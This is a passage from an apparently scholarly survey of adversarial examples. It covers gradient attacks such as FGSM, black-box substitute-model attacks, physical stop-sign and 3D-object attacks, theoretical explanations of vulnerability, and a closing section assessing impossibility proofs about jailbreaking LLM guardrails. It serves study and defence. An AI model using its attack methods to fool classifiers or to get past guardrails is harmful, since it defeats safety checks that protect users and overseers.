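| B | C (different images and layers) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B (different images and layers) | 8.2% | 50% |

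The networks misclassified about 2 per cent of unaltered test images, and less than 3 per cent after the addition of random noise as large as the enlarged changes. So the smallest changes transferred only weakly to a network trained on other images. A change that barely moves an image across one network's decision boundary often fails to move it across another's, and enlarging the change in the same direction makes it much more likely to succeed. An attacker would want the enlarged changes, for the reason Biggio and Roli give against studying only the smallest ones.

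These were small networks that classified digits. Szegedy and colleagues published no transfer rates for photographs and had not yet measured transfer for convolutional networks, the design that AlexNet and most later image classifiers use.

### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS has to compute the gradient many times for each image. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one computation is often enough. Their fast gradient sign method starts with an image x, its true label y and the loss J. The attacker computes the slope of the loss for each pixel value, ignores its size, keeps its sign, and moves every value by ε in that direction:

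x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

θ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed. If a value leaves the permitted range, the attacker sets it back to the nearest permitted value, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, calls clipping.

Suppose an image had only four values, with slopes of +0.5, −2.0, +0.1 and −0.4, and ε were 0.1. The attacker would change the values by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. If the slopes stay constant over that distance, the loss rises by 0.1 × (0.5 + 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.3, and no other set of changes within the bound would raise it more. The method finds the most damaging change exactly for a linear classifier that chooses between two classes, but only approximately for a deep network, because the network's slopes vary along the way.

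The best-known adversarial example comes from this paper. GoogLeNet, a deep network published the same year, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then applied their method to the photograph with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

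The MNIST tests used a much larger bound, ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size is easy to see, but MNIST images consist almost entirely of ink and blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits. A shallow linear classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 79.3 per cent. A maxout network, a type of deep network that misread only about 1 per cent of ordinary digits, misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a convolutional network had an error rate of 87.15 per cent with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values. Another test used a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s, as Biggio and colleagues had done, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

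Different models often made the same mistake. When the maxout network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this agreement and the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks behave too much like linear models.

The fast method is less reliable on large photographs. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a later Google network. It cut accuracy by half even when no pixel value could change by more than 2 out of 255, but raising the limit to 32 reduced accuracy little further. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives the error rate on ImageNet as 63 to 69 per cent over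 that range, so about a third of the images were still labelled correctly.

Kurakin and colleagues improved on this by taking many small steps. Each step moves every value by 1, recomputes the gradient, and clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε. One version steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so that it mistakes a dog for an airplane rather than another breed of dog. With ε set to 8, this version made the network misclassify all 102 images in a sample.

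### An attack through a substitute model

An attacker needs the network's weights to use these methods directly. Without them, the attacker had to train a similar network on a large collection of labelled images. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who had neither the weights nor such a collection. This attacker could only send images to a remote network and read the labels it returned, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer could only see which messages a filter blocked.

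The attacker trains a substitute, as in the earlier experiment on PDF files, but generates most of the training data. The attacker first asks the target to label a small number of suitable images and trains a substitute on those labels. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradient to alter each image slightly in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly. The target labels the new images, which helps to show where its output changes from one label to another. The attacker retrains the substitute on the larger set and repeats the process. Papernot and colleagues had tried choosing queries with random noise, but substitutes trained that way did not learn. Finally, the attacker makes adversarial examples for the substitute and sends them to the target.

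The researchers tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and after 36 hours MetaMind gave them access to a classifier that was 94.97 per cent accurate. They could query it for labels but knew nothing about its design. They started one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad. Each set doubled every round, so the 100 drawings grew to 6,400 images after six rounds.

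The first substitute classified only 81.2 per cent of test digits correctly, and the second only 67 per cent. Yet with ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24 per cent of the examples made for the first and 78.72 per cent of those made for the second. Papernot and colleagues explain that a substitute has to change its label at roughly the same inputs as the target, but can be much less accurate overall. They also say that the substitute's design has limited influence on the result, but in their own comparison of nine designs, transfer ranged from 43 to 76 per cent, so a poor choice of design can make the attack less effective.

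The same approach worked on models hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19 and 88.94 per cent of the adversarial examples respectively. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), these attacks needed labels for only 800 inputs.

The rates are high, but the researchers had created all three target models through their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers trained the Google service used in the experiment on their own data. Google's ready-made image recogniser, which the 2018 paper attacks, was a separate product. MetaMind's classifier was also weak for its day, with about five times the error rate of the maxout network. The experiment showed that keeping a model's weights and training data secret doesn't protect it, but it didn't test a model that anyone depended on.

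Papernot and colleagues also trained their own network on 43 types of German traffic sign, and it misclassified 64 to 69 per cent of their adversarial examples. They illustrate the danger with a stop sign that a network classifies as a yield sign, though they altered the image file rather than a real sign.

### Printed images in front of a camera

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still cause errors after being printed and photographed. They printed altered and unaltered photographs on an office printer, several to a sheet, and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone. They worked in normal indoor lighting and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, without controlling either the light or the angle precisely. A program used square barcodes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the pictures and cut them out, and Inception v3 then labelled them. Each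 test used 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives the share of images labelled correctly when ε was 16 out of 255.

| Method | Altered images, as files | Altered images, photographed | Unaltered images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, one step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

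The fast attack, the crudest, kept its full effect when the images were printed and photographed, while the attack that aimed at the least likely label, which had worked almost perfectly on files, lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many small steps fit the change too closely to exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. They found more evidence for this when they selected only images that the network had confidently mislabelled as files. The network correctly labelled 5.1 per cent of the photographs of these images after the fast attack and 87.5 per cent after the least-likely-label attack.

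They also held some of their prints in front of a phone app that used a different network, and the app gave wrong labels. They gave no success rate for this demonstration. In the main experiment, the attacker had full knowledge of the network and did not try to prepare the images for the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a repeat with six printed images and a newer phone. This time the attack used the network's outputs on photographed prints when computing the changes. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases, with bounds of 2 to 16 on the changes.

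### Objects seen from many angles

A flat print viewed from the front is an easy case for the attacker. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that adversarial attacks would be hard to carry out under realistic changes of view, and that self-driving cars, which see a sign from many distances and angles, were at little risk. Two groups soon responded with attacks designed to work across changing views. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the exchange.

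Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the attack succeed on average over many views. They write t for one way of viewing the object, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and T for the whole range of views. The attacker looks for the surface pattern x′ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

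E is the average over views drawn at random from T. The first term grows as the network becomes more confident in the attacker's chosen label y. The second penalises visible differences between the altered object and the original, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. At each step the attacker draws a new batch of views, computes the gradient through all of them, and adjusts the pattern. For a solid object, the attacker computes the gradient through the program that renders the object as an image.

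They first tested the method on a computer. Inception v3 gave the attacker's label 96.4 per cent of the time on average for 1,000 photographs, each tested under 1,000 random rotations, shifts, rescalings and changes of brightness. For ten simulated 3D objects, each with 20 different target labels, the average was 83.4 per cent. They then printed two objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each from many angles. The network labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. The other wrong labels were often close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The network correctly labelled prints with ordinary colouring.

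The experiment used only two objects, and the researchers had full knowledge of the network. They also note that a pattern must be stronger to survive a wider range of views, and some of their patterns were visible. Still, the experiment answered the objection that a change of angle would always undo the attack.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered road signs to fool a classifier. An attacker can't control what stands behind a sign, and a camera may miss very faint changes, so they altered only a few visible patches on the sign, made to look like graffiti. To find where the classifier was most sensitive, they first computed a change over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured altering few places. They then placed the patches there and computed their colours, using real photographs of signs from various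 distances and angles as well as artificially altered ones. Another penalty discouraged colours that a printer can't reproduce.

They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, photographed it from set positions and filmed it from a car driving towards it. One classifier gave the attackers' chosen label in every photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames. A second did so in 80 per cent of the photographs and 87.5 per cent of the frames. In one of these attacks, the classifier labelled the stop sign as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. The stickers are plainly visible, so the sign is an adversarial example only in Goodfellow's broad sense, not in the sense that Szegedy and colleagues had in mind.

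Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers themselves, and these were 91 and 95.7 per cent accurate on ordinary signs. Each classifier was given images already cropped to the sign. A car also needs a detector, a model that finds the signs in a whole scene, and Lu and colleagues reported that the altered stop sign did not fool the leading detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper and that they had since extended the attack to a detector called YOLO. Researchers tested commercial vehicles later.

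Researchers were meanwhile trying similar attacks on other kinds of input. In 2016 Carlini and colleagues produced sounds that phones obeyed as voice commands but that people heard as unintelligible noise. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish this from a stricter case, in which a recording that sounds innocent, such as a song, carries a command. Text is difficult to change unnoticed because any reader can see a changed word. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) cites early papers on systems that answer questions about a passage and on neural-network policies, which choose an agent's moves, for example in a video game. By 2019 there was enough work outside vision to include in a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*.

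### Why the finding drew attention when it did

Goodfellow thinks a model's errors were hardly worth studying until they became rare. He dates the change to around 2013, when machine learning reached human scores on several benchmarks. He qualifies the comparison with people because they do badly on some ImageNet classes, such as the dhole, a wild dog few can name, and because the test photographs are tidier than the ones people take with their phones.

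This probably isn't the whole explanation. Spam filters were good enough to use by 2004, and researchers attacked them at once, without waiting for human-level scores. But spam filters had opponents from the beginning, while hardly anyone had a motive to deceive a program that sorted photographs. Such a program's mistakes became interesting only when it was good enough for them to be puzzling. The fast gradient sign method must also have helped, since it let anyone with a trained network reproduce the effect in one calculation.

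The order of discovery is less clear than the order of publication. Biggio and colleagues published their gradient attack some months before Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013. But Goodfellow, who co-wrote the Szegedy paper, calls the two discoveries concurrent, and his first written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio. If he is right, Szegedy found the effect before the Biggio paper was out, and so did not rediscover a published gradient attack on neural networks. The 2012 date rests on Goodfellow's word. Even if it is correct, the spam research had already been in print for eight years.

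Work on the subject grew quickly. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed to two attempts to design networks that resist adversarial examples. The 2018 version of Athalye and colleagues' paper lists twelve proposed defences, most from 2017 and 2018, that later attacks had broken. These counts are only a rough measure of growth because they leave out papers on attacks and theory.

Researchers studying deep networks also began to cite the earlier work on spam and malware. Goodfellow and colleagues mention none of it in their 2014 paper, but Kurakin and colleagues cite both Dalvi and Biggio on their second page, and Athalye and colleagues name Biggio beside Szegedy in their first sentence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues alone with first observing the phenomenon, which it defines as a wrong answer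 caused by a change too small for a person to see. The credit is fair under that definition, since none of the earlier attacks had to use changes that people couldn't see.

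## What mathematics says about why learned models can be fooled

### Small changes that add up

The simplest mathematical explanation comes from the 2014 paper in which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method. It begins with linear models, which score an input by a weighted sum of its n values:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

For such a model the slopes are simply the weights. An attacker who wants to raise the score therefore moves each value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

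ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Random noise has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel out. The score typically moves by only about ε times the Euclidean length of the weights:

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

If all n weights have the same size m, the attack moves the score by εmn and the noise moves it by about εm√n, so the attack is √n times as effective. This ratio is about 55 for a colour image 32 pixels square, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for one 224 pixels square, which has 150,528. Equal weights give the attacker the largest ratio. If the weights vary like draws from a bell curve, the ratios fall to about 44 and 310, and if the model uses only one of the values, the ratio is 1.

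This fits the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes that were much smaller. It also explains why training on noisy images is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 added to each pixel. The fast method still caused error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network trained without noise.

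A high ratio doesn't guarantee that the attack will change the label, because the shift also has to be larger than the original score. Suppose someone enlarges a picture by replacing each pixel with a block of four copies, each with the old pixel's weight. The attack now moves the score four times as far, but the original score is also four times as large, so the picture is no easier to attack. More pixels help the attacker if the model relies on many weak clues that partly cancel in an ordinary image but that an attacker can push in the same direction.

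The extension to deep networks is a hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common part, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of these units is exactly linear in a small region around almost any input, but its slopes change from one region to the next. These changes are presumably why attacks that took many small steps worked much better than single-step attacks on ImageNet photographs.

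The argument also doesn't show that deep networks have to be vulnerable. A deep network can stay constant around each training example and still tell the classes apart, which a linear score can't do because it changes at the same rate everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues cite a theorem that a network with one large enough hidden layer can approximate any function to any accuracy, including one that resists small changes to its input. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function. They argue that networks are vulnerable partly because people chose designs that are easy to train.

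### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Other researchers looked for limits that apply to every classifier, regardless of its design or training. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in n dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

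A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet a gradient attack still found errors by moving points only along their own sphere, so that the correct label never changed. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

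Their theorem relates this distance to the error rate. If a classifier errs on a given share of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

z / √n,

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has that share of its area in the upper tail. For an error rate of 1 per cent, z is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to less than 2 in a million.

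The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shape of a given size has the smallest region around it. On a sphere, errors are kept as far as possible from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole. But in many dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to its equator. The height of a random point above the equator roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A cap that covers 1 per cent of the surface therefore begins only 2.33/√n above the equator, and most points are about that close to the cap. This effect, called concentration of measure, means that in high dimensions a set that takes up a fair share of the space can be close to nearly everything else.

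The theorem covers any rule that makes errors, whether or not a computer learned it. It doesn't apply to a perfect rule, which is easy to write for this task because it only has to measure the distance from the centre. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose units square their inputs, which suits the problem better. With 50 million training points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With 1 million, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but its boundary was misplaced along most of the 500 axes, and the attack succeeded.

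In another run, they started the same network from a perfect solution and continued training. Adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, and the worst errors became much worse while the average loss fell. Geometry therefore explains why a few errors lie close to most points, but training produced the errors.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a further reason to look at the learning method. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest stored example, fails on the outer sphere because a random point there is typically closer to a random point on the inner sphere (about 1.64 away) than to another on the outer sphere (about 1.84 away). Another method in the same paper produces a classifier that is nearly perfect even under attack.

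Gilmer and colleagues present the spheres as a first case to analyse. Real photographs don't lie evenly on two spheres, and the bound can't be applied to them without knowing how they are spread through the space of possible images.

### When even a perfect classifier is close to its boundary

Shafahi and colleagues reached a broader conclusion in *Are adversarial examples inevitable*. They treat every possible image as a point in a cube with n dimensions, one for each pixel value between 0 and 1. Each class has a density, which shows how its images are spread through the cube, and U is the highest value of that density. The theorem applies to a class whose label the classifier gives to less than half of the cube. If ε now stands for the Euclidean length of the change, a random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε with a probability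 of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate it.

The proof again uses an isoperimetric inequality. Images with a different label make up at least half of the cube's volume. Extending the region they occupy by ε in all directions covers all but a tiny fraction of the cube. At most U times that fraction of the class's images lie outside the extended region.

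If a class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99 per cent of its images. This is a small distance, since two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions are about 23 apart. If the change is divided equally among the 3,072 pixel values, each moves by fewer than 5 of the usual 255 steps. In an image with 150,528 values, each moves by less than one step.

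The bound applies even to a perfect classifier, because it counts any change of label as an adversarial example, even if the correct label changes too. A person sorting images also divides up the cube, so if the assumption about density held for photographs, a barely visible change would be enough to make a person label most of them differently. Ordinary experience suggests that it isn't, which makes the bound doubtful for photographs.

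The bound's weakness is its dependence on U. Suppose that the images in a class use only half the available range of each value. With 3,072 values, they fit into 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. Real classes probably fill much less of the cube. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that natural images of one kind vary in only about 20 dimensions.

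Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by shrinking high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which changes the number of pixels but not the subject. They found that the share of the space a class occupies falls exponentially as resolution rises. They also cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined in this way. Confinement alone doesn't guarantee robustness, but it removes the grounds for calling adversarial examples inevitable.

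Yet in the same experiments, attacks on a range of networks became easier as resolution rose. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing just any error, and the difference shrank at higher resolutions. The theorem's conclusion therefore seems to hold for real networks, although its main assumption doesn't hold for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry and data together or the networks' design.

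### How many examples robustness needs

A task may have a robust solution that a learner can't find from the available examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robustness can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy does.

Their main model has two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a hidden centre θ, a list of n numbers of typical size 1. Each example is θ multiplied by y, with bell-curve noise added to each number. The noise has a standard deviation σ proportional to the fourth root of n, so in high dimensions it is much larger than the signal in any single number. But a classifier can combine all n numbers, and if the constant of proportionality is small enough, one labelled example is enough to build a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate.

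Now let an attacker change every number by up to ε. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can then do much better than guessing unless it has at least about

ε²√n

examples, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. For moderate values of ε, roughly that many are also enough.

The proof depends on how accurately a learner can estimate θ. After N examples, the learner's best estimate of each number in θ typically has a size of about √N/σ, because the noise hides most of the true value. If ε is larger than that, the attacker can shift every number in the input far enough to cancel everything the learner has found out. So √N/σ must exceed ε, which means N must be at least about ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √n, the number of examples needed for a given ε grows in proportion to √n. An image with 150,528 values has 49 times as many as one with 3,072, so in this model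 it would need 7 times as many examples.

Unlike the results on spheres and cubes, this one is specifically about learning. Anyone who knew θ could write down a robust classifier without data. The difficulty comes from inferring many small numbers from noisy examples.

The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of noise. In a second model, each value is either +1 or −1, and the noise sometimes flips it. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every value to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes all the attacker's changes and needs no extra data. Schmidt and colleagues compared this model to MNIST, whose images are nearly all black or white. Rounding would destroy much of a photograph, which has many shades in between, but nobody has shown that photographs follow the bell-curve model either. More data did help with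 the spheres, where Gilmer and colleagues' network of squaring units was vulnerable after 1 million examples and perfect after 50 million.

### A task on which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described a task on which the most accurate classifier is necessarily vulnerable to adversarial attacks, however much data it is trained on.

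Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p, say 95 per cent, and −y otherwise. It also has n weak features, each drawn at random from a bell curve with mean η times y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the average of all n is very informative. Suppose n is 3,072 and η is 3/√n, or about 0.054. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√n, so the expected value of the average is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one that uses the strong feature.

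An attacker who can change each feature by 2η, about 0.11, can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. This change is small compared with the noise in any one feature, but it gives the weak features the same distribution as those of the opposite class, so the classifier that averages them is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The strong feature stays close to +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95 per cent accuracy.

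Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier has an ordinary error rate of δ, the theorem caps its accuracy under this attack at δ × p/(1 − p). When p is 95 per cent, that cap is 19 times the error rate.

| Accuracy on ordinary examples | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 95% | 95% |

The reason is that some attacked examples are indistinguishable from ordinary examples of the other class. If an example has label +1 and a strong feature of +1, the attack makes its weak features point to −1, so it looks like an ordinary −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. Such examples make up only 5 per cent of the −1 class, but a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy has to get most of them right, by relying on the weak features over the strong one. It will therefore also label the attacked example −1, which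 is wrong.

The bound holds for any classifier on this task, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data. It arises only if the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the attacker can reverse the weak features without changing the correct label. If p were 100 per cent, a classifier could rely on the strong feature and be both accurate and robust. Experiments are needed to show whether photographs contain such weak but useful patterns, and researchers have looked for them under the name of non-robust features.

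For some data, the conflict seems avoidable in principle. In Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits, any two from different classes differed by at least 0.76 in at least one pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 could not turn two such digits into the same image, because changing both would close a gap of only 0.6. A classifier could therefore label both correctly under attack. The comparison does not show whether training can find a classifier that also does this for new digits.

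### The size of network that a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), considered the size of the model. A model whose output changes slowly as the input changes is harder to attack. They measured this by the steepest rate of change anywhere, known as the Lipschitz constant, L. Their theorem applies to models that fit their training labels more closely than the noise in those labels would allow a perfect rule to do, which means that they have partly memorised the noise. If such a model has P adjustable numbers and learned from N examples with n values each, then L must be at least about

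√(Nn/P),

again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

A model can fit N labels with about N adjustable numbers. To fit them while keeping its steepest slope, L, low, it needs about Nn, where n is the number of values in each input. For the 60,000 MNIST training images of 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million adjustable numbers. A model with only 60,000 could still fit the labels, but its steepest slope would have to be about 28 times as great.

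The proof compares the probability that a single function fits the noise with the number of functions the model can express. In high dimensions, concentration of measure makes a slowly changing function nearly constant on most inputs. Any one such function is therefore very unlikely to match the random errors in N labels, with a probability that falls exponentially with Nn/L². A model with P adjustable numbers can express roughly e^P different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. One of them is likely to match the errors only if P is at least about Nn/L², and rearranging this gives the formula.

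This result concerns learned models, since a rule that someone wrote without looking at noisy labels has no noise to memorise. It assumes that the labels contain noise, that the adjustable numbers stay within a reasonable range, and that the inputs come from a fairly small number of groups, with measure concentrating within each group. If photographs vary in few dimensions, n should be much smaller than the number of pixels, which should also make the required size much smaller.

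The theorem gives only a minimum, so a larger network may still have steep slopes if training doesn't use the extra capacity for smoothness. A high L also doesn't prove that attacks are easy, since the steepest slope may lie far from any real input.

### Convolutional networks before training

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) proves the theorem that comes closest to the network designs people use for images. It covers convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, with two classes and randomly drawn weights. For any given input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step changes the label with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The length of the step doesn't grow with the number of input values, n. If most of those values are not close to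 zero, the step is therefore about 1/√n of the length of the input, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design.

The proof has three parts. With high probability, the network's score for the input is at most some constant a, while the length of its gradient is at least another constant C. The gradient also stays nearly the same close to the input, changing by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. An attacker who follows the gradient over that distance therefore always has a slope of at least 2C/3, and moves the score by at least

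(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3.

That is more than a, so the score changes sign, which changes the label. The hardest step is to show that the gradient changes so little. Daniely and Mehalel do this by splitting each layer into frequencies and bounding how much the layer can amplify each one. The straight-line approximation used in the linear argument is thus provably good enough for these networks.

Earlier proofs covered fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. A paper by Daniely had also shown that adversarial examples exist in convolutional networks, but at a greater distance from the original input and without a way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel's new result requires a fixed number of layers, a limit on how much the layers widen, and smooth units. The last condition rules out ReLU, though they expect a similar proof to work for it.

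The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes random weights, which developers use to start training. "Most" in the title means most random draws of those weights. An untrained network hasn't learned its task, so its labels are arbitrary and the attack only swaps one arbitrary label for another. The theorem suggests that training doesn't have to introduce this sensitivity, because it already exists, but the proof doesn't show how much of it remains after training.

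### A proof about guardrails

A more widely publicised proof concerns large language models, the learned models behind chatbots. Companies surround these models with guardrails, which are rules, filters and other checks meant to block harmful requests. Jailbreaking means finding a prompt that gets past them. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in the May–June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Vassilev (2026) argues that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts", which means that some prompt can always get past them. NIST, where he works, announced the result in June.

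The full proof is in the preprint, Vassilev (2025). It assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids certain prompts, and there are infinitely many of these because an attacker can always lengthen one with harmless text. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. Vassilev proves that, for any checker, some true statement has no proof that the checker will accept.

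This adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a large number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, someone could write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it finds a verified case, then outputs that prompt. The program has to contain n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For large n, the whole program would therefore be shorter than n bits, yet it would output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction,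 so the checker can never verify such a statement.

The argument about program length is standard, but the step from it to jailbreaks is flawed. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of the shortest program that outputs x, not about whether x breaks the policy or whether a guardrail would stop it. Vassilev defines the set of forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the policy already blocks the prompt in the proof. A guardrail can refuse a prompt without knowing how compressible it is. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is useless, but it is finite and can't be jailbroken. Any valid impossibility theorem therefore has to require that the guardrails let acceptable prompts through, and this one doesn't.

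Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. He rightly observes that the limits are so large that no organisation could check every prompt, but that is a point about the work required, which the theorem does not measure.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a more careful result about a model's outputs. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a given text breaks the policy. This is because an exact guard would be such a program, and any such program could serve as an exact guard.

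Unlike a ban on certain phrases, a ban on computer programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable, meaning that no method can correctly tell for every program whether it is forbidden. Someone could write a program that first runs an arbitrary calculation and does harm only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always predict whether a calculation will end. For an undecidable policy, any guard that blocks all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones. If outputs have a maximum length, a guard that blocks exactly the forbidden outputs always exists, even if nobody knows how to build it.

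*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century. A time limit makes safety decidable, but for some programs a checker that is never wrong must take nearly all of that time. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such obstacles were unusual and came mainly from programs designed to cause them.

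These proofs don't use gradients, training data or anything else specific to learned models, so they would apply just as well to a filter that a person wrote by hand. Vassilev presents this generality as a strength, but it also means the proofs can't explain why a deep network mistakes a slightly altered image of a panda for a gibbon.

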